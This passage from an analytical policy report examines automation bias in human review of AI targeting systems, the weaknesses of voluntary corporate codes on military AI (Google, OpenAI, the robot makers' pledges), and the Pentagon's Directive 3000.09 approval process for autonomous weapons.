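| The same, with half of the objections overruled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 60 |

More time alone can't bring the number of missed errors below 50, because half of the errors can't be detected from what the reviewer sees. For example, War on the Rocks (2026) describes software that discards the alternatives and presents a single "best" target, so the commander has nothing to compare it with. An independent source makes more errors visible. A new drone image, for instance, might show that a family has moved into a house that the telephone data still links to a militant.

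A second reviewer helps only if that person can catch errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each independently catch 30 per cent of wrong targets, 49 out of every 100 get past both. If they look at the same screen and overlook the same things, 70 get past both.

Careful review also takes a lot of staff time. One person who spends 20 seconds on each target can review 1,000 in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the work takes about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. An army that adopts the software to save staff will be reluctant to add them back as reviewers.

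Commanders will also be tempted to overrule objections, because many objections will be mistaken. Suppose the reviewer in the starting case also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct targets. The reviewer then raises 45 mistaken objections and 30 justified ones, so a commander who investigates them will find that the software was right more often than the reviewer. If the commander then discourages objections, the reviewer will stop raising justified ones too.

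### When the person is the weaker part

People make serious mistakes without a machine's help, sometimes by rejecting correct information from one. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. One of the officers who described Lavender said they trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier in mourning, after attacks in which everyone had lost somebody.

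Adding software that makes fewer errors per target than analysts do should make each strike safer, even with an imperfect reviewer, but it can increase total harm if it also produces many more targets. Suppose analysts working alone produce 100 targets and get 20 of them wrong. Software with half that error rate produces 1,000 targets, and a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of its errors leaves 70 wrong ones. The error rate is lower, but there are more than three times as many wrong targets. Shereshevsky has a related worry about lawful targets. Armies have always left some of these alone because they lacked the means to attack them all, and fast target production removes that limit.

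Some defences leave operators no time to approve each shot. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears nine kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds, so a crew facing ten of them would have three seconds for each. In 2003, the Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused any damage. The Defense Science Board called this missile defence a substantial success in the same report in which it criticised the shootdowns.

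The two findings suggest different rules for different targets. A battery can fire automatically at objects that fly like ballistic missiles but wait for its crew to confirm anything that might be an aircraft. These rules would not have helped the F/A-18 pilot, because the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Commanders also have to switch the automatic mode on and off according to the threat, and keep friendly aircraft away from the batteries while it is on.

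### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Independent checks have the best support. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs against automation bias make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Wrong labels did not mislead the Australian trainees, who could see the stranger for themselves. The British inquiry judged that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The commander who reviewed its report recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a control authority after take-off, which would have revealed the fault before the Tornado returned.

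The evidence that training reduces automation bias is weaker than it first appears. The Political Declaration on military AI asks states to train personnel for this purpose, and the cadets' results are encouraging. But nobody assigned people at random to receive West Point's training, so the experiment cannot show that the training caused the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introductory course could even do harm if it moves people from knowing nothing to knowing a little. The content of the training matters too, since the Patriot crew was fully trained and its training contributed to the problem. It seems reasonable to have operators practise with false alarms and to tell them how often the system errs in conditions like theirs.

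On-screen explanations have mixed results. More detailed information removed the Israeli participants' preference for human officers. But Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

The evidence for limiting workload is mostly indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied the time and also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. None of the military experiments tested the freedom to refuse or varied how many targets a person had to review in an hour, which is the figure an army would need to set a limit. Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with whole teams could show what happens when standing procedures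 call for operators to trust a system more than they should.

An army could measure how often its own reviewers catch a machine's mistakes. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see how many their screeners notice. In an exercise, a targeting cell could mix known false targets into the queue its officers review, at about the rate expected in war, and count how many they reject under different time limits.

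## Whether voluntary industry codes are adequate

Technology companies and robot makers have published several voluntary codes about weapons, but none would be enough to keep people in control of autonomous weapons. Some never applied to the companies that build such weapons, and others ended when the companies that wrote them changed their minds.

Five questions help in judging a code:

- **Coverage:** does it forbid the harmful use, and do the companies likely to engage in that use belong to it?
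- **Precision:** is the wording definite enough for someone to show a breach?
- **Checking:** can outsiders find out whether the company keeps its promise?
- **Cost:** does a company lose anything by breaking it?
- **Durability:** does the promise survive competition and new management?

A sweeping voluntary ban covers more uses, but a company also has more reason to drop it when an army offers a contract.

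### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of its employees objected, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract, according to SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The protest led to this decision before Google had any code on such work.

A week later, on 7 June, Google published its principles for artificial intelligence, which it called "concrete standards". They listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

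The wording clearly covered a gun turret, but it was unclear whether it covered Maven, the work that had caused the protest. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of Maven's software is to analyse pictures, while a critic could have argued that it directly facilitates air strikes, and the text gives no way to decide between them. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) called the pledge vague on the day the principles were published. The principles also named no outside body to check Google's work, and the company reserved the right to adapt its approach over time.

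On 4 February 2025, Google removed the entire section of its AI principles on applications it would not pursue, according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). It is hard to think of a weapons contract that would plainly breach those words. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, justified the change by citing a "global competition" for leadership in artificial intelligence.

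The pledge lasted six years and eight months. It may have kept some engineers off weapons work in that time, but a major weapons programme can easily take longer to get from a written requirement to a fielded system.

### The pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in July 2018. Its signatories promise that they "will neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. At the launch, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge (Future of Life Institute, 2018). By April 2026 it had 5,218 signatures.

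As written, the pledge covers more conduct than any other code discussed here, because it extends from initial design to battlefield use. Its weakness is that the signatory organisations the institute named at the launch included Google DeepMind, University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation and Clearpath Robotics, but no major arms maker. A university gives up very little by promising not to trade in weapons. The individual signatures could matter more, since arms makers need people who understand machine learning, but a few thousand refusals worldwide are unlikely to leave them short of staff.

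In the pledge, "support" could mean anything from selling a component to publishing a paper on image recognition. The pledge describes the weapons as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, which would include Phalanx guns, which few people object to. Nobody is responsible for interpreting the text, asking signatories for reports or expelling those who break it.

Hassabis and his laboratory, DeepMind, both signed the pledge. He did not break it in 2025 by defending Google's decision to drop its ban on weapons work, because dropping the ban is different from doing the work. But if Google later supplied software for a weapon covered by the pledge, no one would have the authority to decide whether DeepMind had supported that weapon.

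Signatories presented the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) as a substitute for missing laws. They called on governments to adopt strong rules against these weapons and said they held themselves to a high standard because such rules were absent.

### Armed robot dogs

In October 2022 six robot makers signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. People had been posting videos of guns strapped to four-legged robots. One video from that July showed a Unitree robot firing a weapon, according to Military Times (2022).

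In an open letter, robotics companies promised that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" and that they would not support others in doing so. The letter, which Crowe (2022) reprinted in full in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, has two large gaps. The signatories review their customers' plans only "when possible", and they say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws, so they do not object to the armed machines that armies already have.

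Nineteen months later, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back training alongside soldiers. *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon*, a Guardian report carried by AOL, noted that Unitree's name was clearly visible on the robot's side. The company denied selling to the Chinese military, and it was unclear how the army had obtained the robot.

This does not prove that Unitree broke its promise. If the army bought the robot from a dealer and mounted the rifle without Unitree's help, Unitree did not arm it. Unitree's cheapest model of that type costs $1,600, and the company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, or about 50 a day, according to figures in The Standard's *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. Nobody can investigate every buyer's plans at that price and volume, let alone those of second-hand buyers.

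Outsiders have little chance of discovering what happened. An observer told the research firm Kharon that Chinese rules restrict what anyone may publish about the military, so Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots. The letter provides no penalty. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, which limits the American armed forces' future use of its technology. The listing has a commercial cost, but the Pentagon imposed it because it considers Unitree a contributor to China's defence industry.

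The signatories said that their commitment was not enough and asked for laws. In a statement to Axios, Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, called for "policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing" the robots (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022).

From 29 December 2026, Chinese manufacturers will need licences to export certain legged robots, including those that weigh at least 80 kilograms or can reach 20 kilometres an hour, according to the Romanian report *China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți* ("China no longer wants some of its most advanced robots"). Unlike the letter, the rule sets limits that an inspector can check. But it controls exports and does not stop anyone in China from arming a robot. Many of Unitree's smaller models may also be exempt. Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* reports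 that the Chinese army showed two robot dogs at an exercise in Cambodia, the larger of which weighed about 50 kilograms. Neither would need a licence on account of its weight.

### OpenAI's changing rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the clearest ban of all. Its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare", so any contract with an army would have been an obvious breach. Even then, the company would not say whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

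OpenAI then deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a rule against using its service to "develop or use weapons". According to Army Technology, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. That was a fair reason to make an exception, but hardly to remove the whole ban. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman told The Intercept that the narrower rule could allow OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development in a strict sense. In its log of changes, OpenAI wrote only that the revision made the policy "clearer" and gave "more service-specific guidance", without mentioning that it had removed the ban.

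In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work and announced three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is narrower. Under it, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause applies only if another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's own standard refers to appropriate human judgment rather than control, so a lawyer could argue that the clause rarely applies. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably answer that both sides intended the clause to cover judgment as well.

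OpenAI also says that the contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes this, arguing that contract law does not usually work that way and that the Pentagon can change many of these rules.

OpenAI's technical safeguards may do more than the clause. The company runs its models on cloud servers, with its own filters and security-cleared staff involved, and does not install them on drones or other devices. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is true of a munition that must keep working when jamming cuts its link. But command software in a data centre could choose targets and send drones to them, and Bondar and Mande would count such software as an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's filters might detect this use, but the public has no way to check, and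 The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that the company was observing its limits. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

Protest did change this agreement. Some employees publicly questioned the deal and some users cancelled their accounts, and within days the company and the Pentagon added terms, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. The additions restrict surveillance of Americans but do not tighten the clause on weapons.

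In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for all its work with security agencies. It will not support systems that engage targets by themselves "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". People must make informed decisions about the type of target and the limits on time and area, but they need not decide on each action. The launch officer who sent a radar-seeking munition over the desert would meet this standard. Work on targeting is "not categorically disallowed". Yet the company repeated its unconditional red line that same month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Perhaps the red line describes the present Pentagon contract and the principles describe what OpenAI might accept in future ones, in which case the stricter promise lasts only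 as long as the present contract.

The terms for ordinary customers changed again on 20 November. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use" and require the company's approval for any national security purpose. OpenAI may grant selected partners "case-by-case exceptions" to certain restrictions, though they must still preserve human judgment over the use of force. The July principles compare the company's future decisions to case law, which would make the rules clearer as examples accumulate. But OpenAI promises to share these precedents only within the company, so outsiders could not use them to argue that a new exception was inconsistent with an old one.

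### Companies that sell to armies

Ghost Robotics, an American company, sells robot dogs to US special forces, and arms makers have mounted guns on its machines. Jiren Parikh, its chief executive at the time, said the company would not dictate how government customers use the robots. Its only restriction is on who can buy them, and it sells to the United States and allied governments.

Limits on who a developer sells to are easier to check than promises about how its weapons will be used, because exports leave records. But such limits do not ensure human control, since an allied army can also deploy a weapon without proper supervision.

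Anduril's chief executive has indicated that the operator of an Altius drone makes the final decision to attack. He was describing that product, and he did not commit the company to the same arrangement in future ones. A customer who wanted an operator to approve every attack would need to have that requirement written into the contract and built into the software.

| Code | Coverage | Precision | Checking | Cost of a breach | Durability |
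|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Google's own weapons work | Clear for weapons, unclear for targeting software | No outside check | Protest and bad publicity | Dropped in 2025 |
| Pledge of 2018 | Every stage, but no major arms maker named at the launch | "Support" has no definition | No outside check | Bad publicity | Still open for signature |
| Robot makers, 2022 | Signatories' general-purpose robots | Weakened by "when possible" | Chance sightings | No penalty in the letter | Armed Unitree robot on television in 2024 |
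| OpenAI, before 2024 | All military use | Clear | OpenAI would not discuss enforcement | Loss of access for customers | Dropped in January 2024 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Weapons, with possible exceptions | Depends on what is "appropriate" | OpenAI can check, the public cannot | Loss of access or of the contract | New texts throughout 2026 |
| Ghost Robotics | Choice of customers only | Clear | Partly, through export records | Bad publicity | Depends on management |

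### What codes can contribute

Companies can act much faster than diplomats. The robot makers published their letter about three months after the video of the armed Unitree robot, while the Geneva talks took more than twelve years to produce a non-binding text. But a company can also withdraw its promise almost immediately.

Engineers also know things that diplomats and legislators may miss. OpenAI recognises in its principles that human reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack time to assess it, and offers to design tools that make it practical to review an action, intervene or switch the system off. The robot makers promised to explore technical features that would make misuse harder. For example, a manufacturer might program a robot to shut down when it detects the recoil of a gun. Only the manufacturer can easily build such a feature, and it would work even if the buyer had lied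 about their plans, though a skilled owner could probably remove it.

A public promise gives critics a standard for judging a company. People who doubted OpenAI's agreement compared its terms with the red lines the company had announced, and OpenAI had to explain the difference. Without the red lines, they could still have objected, but OpenAI would have had less to explain.

Voluntary rules sometimes become binding. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments. They drew up safety recommendations the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made safety guidelines a condition of its research grants. Governments can also write a code into their contracts, as some have done with the private security industry's code of conduct. The campaign against autonomous weapons has not yet had a comparable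 success. More states want a treaty now than in 2018, but it is hard to tell whether the scientists' pledge contributed.

### When a rival says yes

An army that wants an autonomous weapon needs only one willing supplier. Suppose that five companies could do the work and that each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. With ten companies it is about 89 per cent. If each of the ten had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the army would still have about a 40 per cent chance of finding a supplier.

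In practice, companies influence each other's decisions. A strong shared norm could lead them all to refuse, which would help. But each refusal also makes the contract more attractive to the remaining bidders, because they face less competition. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons, and OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within days. Boston Dynamics will not arm its robot dogs, but a customer can go to Ghost Robotics instead.

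Voluntary codes should work best where few companies can supply the product. Only a handful of laboratories make the most capable AI models, so their refusal to supply them could cause a real delay. But many firms can build a small attack drone with image-recognition software from commercial parts, and most of the weapons closest to full autonomy today are of this kind.

A law would remove much of the competitive pressure on companies with codes, because it would bind their rivals too. This may be why these companies keep asking for one. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of artificial intelligence, but it gives up little by doing so until Congress writes a bill that restricts something OpenAI wants to sell.

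### "Nobody elected these companies"

Some people object to limits set by companies, even sensible ones. Voters choose the government, which answers to courts and the legislature for its use of force, while a chief executive answers to a board and shareholders. On this view, a company that decides which weapons its country may have is taking over a public decision. OpenAI accepts much of this, writing in its July principles that it "is not elected" and that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use artificial intelligence.

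The objection is weakest when a company only declines to sell. The state can still buy from someone else or build the system itself, and democracies do not normally oblige firms to make weapons. The objection is stronger when the state has no alternative, because one firm's refusal then works as a veto. It is stronger still when armed forces already depend on a product that the supplier can switch off during an operation. A company can address that part of the objection by stating its limits before the sale and agreeing to a notice period for any withdrawal.

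Even if companies should leave decisions about human control of autonomous weapons to governments, governments may not have made them. In the United States, the main rule on the human role in these weapons is still the Pentagon's own directive, so an engineer who defers to democratic decisions may find that no legislature has voted on the question. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued after the February agreement that people should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies for their safety, according to The Decoder.

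OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes an initiative the company launched in August 2026 to give public oversight bodies tools, training and expertise. Many of these bodies lack technical staff, but they would depend on a supplier to teach them how to examine its own customers. Legislatures that want independent scrutiny will have to pay for some experts of their own.

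## The Pentagon's approval process for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, approved it.

The directive would allow the Pentagon to field a weapon that finds and attacks people by itself, if senior officials approved it and military lawyers found it lawful. Many people mistakenly believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop, a phrase that does not occur in the text. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote several studies described earlier, ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for approval. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

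A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

### Which weapons it covers

The directive applies throughout the department, from a weapon's design to its use in combat, and covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. It also excludes mines, although landmines fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

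Systems "that are not weapon systems" are outside it too. A program that only proposes targets to an analyst probably falls under this exclusion.

The directive's categories correspond to the human roles described earlier. A semi-autonomous weapon has a person in the loop, an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon has a person on the loop, and other autonomous weapons leave people out of the loop. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, used "human operator" where the current one uses "operator". The change makes no practical difference because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

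The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. An autonomous weapon *can* choose its own targets, whereas a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to attack only targets an operator chose. A drone meets both definitions if its software can choose targets but the army intends to use it only against targets its pilots mark. The directive's flowchart gives priority to intention, so this drone is treated as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The chair of the Geneva talks judged systems by what they can do, so the same drone could count as autonomous there.

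The directive classes missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, has only the operator's chosen targets in view. Suppose a crew fires at a ship 100 kilometres away that is moving at 15 knots, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second. By the time it arrives, about five and a half minutes later, the ship could be anywhere within 2.6 kilometres of its last known position. This hardly matters in an empty sea, but near a fishing fleet the missile may home in on the wrong vessel. The directive sets no minimum probability, so the missile apparently counts as semi-autonomous in both places as long as the crew's tactics are the best available.

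### The duty to design for human judgment

Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines minor terms such as "operating state" but does not define "appropriate".

This duty requires the weapon to be designed so that people can exercise judgment. A separate clause requires the people who use it to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. They can exercise that judgment long before the strike. An officer who chooses the area, the hour and the type of target for a loitering munition may already have exercised all the judgment that the Pentagon considers appropriate.

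Engineers will find other requirements easier to meet. The operator's display must be readily understandable, show the system's status, and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine does. "Relevant personnel" must be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources. In the earlier example of the ambulance strike, the operator could not have explained the 0.94 score on the screen, but an army could argue that the relevant personnel were the engineers.

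The directive also allows for some error. It requires designers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. This is sensible, because any weapon that fires carries some risk of an unintended engagement. But the directive does not define an acceptable level in numbers. It leaves that to work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing.

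### Two weapons on the flowchart

Autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding, unless the armed forces intend to use them only in an exempt way. The directive exempts four uses:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment ("materiel") as targets;
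- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again by attacking only materiel;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming it.

Weapons in these groups still go through the ordinary rules for buying and testing, and still need a legal review.

Suppose the US Navy proposed a ship's gun like the Phalanx today. The gun selects its own targets, so it would not count as semi-autonomous, and no earlier approval would cover it. But it would qualify for the exemption for defending crewed platforms, because sailors supervise it and can stop it, and it fires at incoming missiles to protect a crewed ship from attacks that leave little time to react. The navy would document this conclusion and proceed under the ordinary acquisition rules.

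The exemption depends on how the navy uses the gun. On an uncrewed ship, the gun would need the senior review unless somebody could intervene over a communications link. It would also need the review if the navy wanted it to fire at swimmers, who are not materiel. It is less clear whether a small boat with people aboard counts as materiel, a term the directive leaves to a separate Pentagon dictionary. Commanders also need specific approval before they use or modify the gun for anything outside the exemptions.

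A loitering munition that searches an area for one type of air-defence radar would probably need approval from senior officials. Its launch officer chooses a category of target. The glossary does not count a particular model of tank or aircraft as a "specific target group", and presumably a model of radar isn't one either, so the munition is autonomous. No exemption applies, because it is used to attack rather than defend and has an explosive warhead. If the senior officials refuse approval, the flowchart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

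If engineers removed the search mode, the munition could dive only on a radar that its operator had marked, so it would be semi-autonomous and exempt from review. Restoring the mode in a software update would make the review necessary again, because the directive covers modifications to existing weapons and weapons with both modes.

Under these rules, the camera-guided munition in the ambulance example doesn't need senior review, because a person approved the target and that makes it semi-autonomous. The radar munition must pass senior review twice, even though people had more control over it. The duty to design for human judgment applies to both, but no senior official has to check whether ten seconds and a cropped picture are enough for the operator to exercise that judgment.

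The military service that wants a weapon normally decides whether to submit it for review. Pentagon guidance must require officials to document each exemption. A working group of policy, legal, testing and engineering staff can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when the service requests that advice.

### What the reviewers have to verify

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

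For the largest programmes, formal development starts at "Milestone B", a decision point in Pentagon acquisition. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. Horowitz stressed that the directive does not cover science and technology work, so engineers can build and test a prototype before any of these officials sees it. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon acquired it. Sending a prototype to a war therefore counts as fielding, but tests, exercises and experiments do not.

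| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training confirm it |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to stay within what commanders and operators intend, or to stop or seek their input | No separate item |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
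| Failure and tampering | The design minimises them | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and display | No separate item | Operators have adequate training and can readily understand the display |
| Principles for artificial intelligence | Plans ensure consistency | Deployment and use will be consistent |
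| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The gaps in the last column are surprising. For the radar munition, civilian safety depends mainly on the size of the search area, the time limit and the rate of false matches. Officials check the design for these limits at the start, but before fielding they can rely only on the general test results and the legal review. The directive does require testing to give confidence that a weapon stays within its intended time and area, so a careful reviewer would ask for that evidence anyway.

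The officials must verify that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour, but a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive has no test for "substantially". A munition whose software is updated every month might never change enough in one month to need a review, yet be a very different weapon after two years.

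Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review in a case of urgent military need. The duty to design for human judgment, the testing requirements and the separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers.

### What is known about the reviews

Almost nothing is publicly known about individual reviews. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish its decisions or the number of weapons it has reviewed, and the department does not appear to have released a list of those decisions. Under the statutes described earlier, Congress gets an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons and notice of waivers. Outsiders don't know whether the officials have ever refused a weapon, so they can't tell whether the review is a serious obstacle or a formality.

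There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because an enemy could exploit knowledge of a munition's target profile or time limit. But that reason hardly applies to annual totals of approvals, refusals and waivers.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 artificial intelligence projects, including software that identifies targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines could employ ten people but had filled three posts by February, and the auditors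 thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and nothing shows that any of them needed a senior review. But when a weapon does need one, the reviewers must verify that a monitoring regime is in place and that the weapon will follow the department's AI principles. They will have trouble verifying this if the project team doesn't know.

Among critics of the 2023 revision, Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into service, while Human Rights Watch (2023) found no radical change from 2012. Human Rights Watch accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures, but called them an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

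The Pentagon replied that little had changed. Garamone (2023) wrote in a Pentagon news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the policy was the same and attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. Horowitz described "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and pointed to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. This answers Klare better than it answers Human Rights Watch, which objected to the policy itself.

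Others criticise the terminology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. A contributor to Just Security complains that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous oversights when armed forces deploy the weapons. The Pentagon's standard is deliberately flexible because the human role that suits missile defence would not suit a strike in a city. That is a good reason to avoid one rule for every weapon, but the directive could have given worked examples.

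### A new doctrine and a late revision

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, guides commanders and their staffs in planning attacks. According to Bloomberg, it covers future systems in which artificial intelligence initiates actions, but it does not replace the approval process. The directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to bring new capabilities into doctrine "in accordance with this directive". The doctrine's description of systems that "initiate actions" would fit both software that can start an attack by itself while people watch and software that can only send out a surveillance drone or suggest a target. The first is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and needs the senior review unless it serves one of the exempt defensive purposes. The directive may not require any review of the second.

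On 5 June 2026 the president ordered an update to the directive, due by 3 September, and the defence secretary must review the text every year after that, according to CSIS. No updated version seems to have been published by 4 December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

The Pentagon is preparing to buy and field many more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to nominate its commander by 7 January. None of the milestones the article lists concerns the directive. The Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance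 Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If many of these weapons choose their own targets, the same few officials will have far more reviews to conduct.

Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which could include developing and buying weapons. The directive makes the heads of the military departments, the commander of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. The new command's weapons would still need approval, but the directive does not specify who must submit them.

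### The human-control provisions in the 2027 defence bill

Congress may turn part of the directive into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill that would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", the Arms Control Association reported. These systems would have to be designed and used in a way that "enables commanders and operators to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

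Small Wars Journal (2026) credits the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" to Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee took much of the text from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and added substantial parts of Kelly's. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines the phrase as a human's ability with respect to a weapon system. Under that definition, "responsibility" is primarily about what a person can do, whereas in ordinary English it is about who takes the blame.

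| Subject | Directive | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus ultimate human responsibility |
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions; supervised weapons must let operators end an engagement | Human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control |
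| Records | Data sources that relevant personnel can audit | Records of target-selection data and logic |
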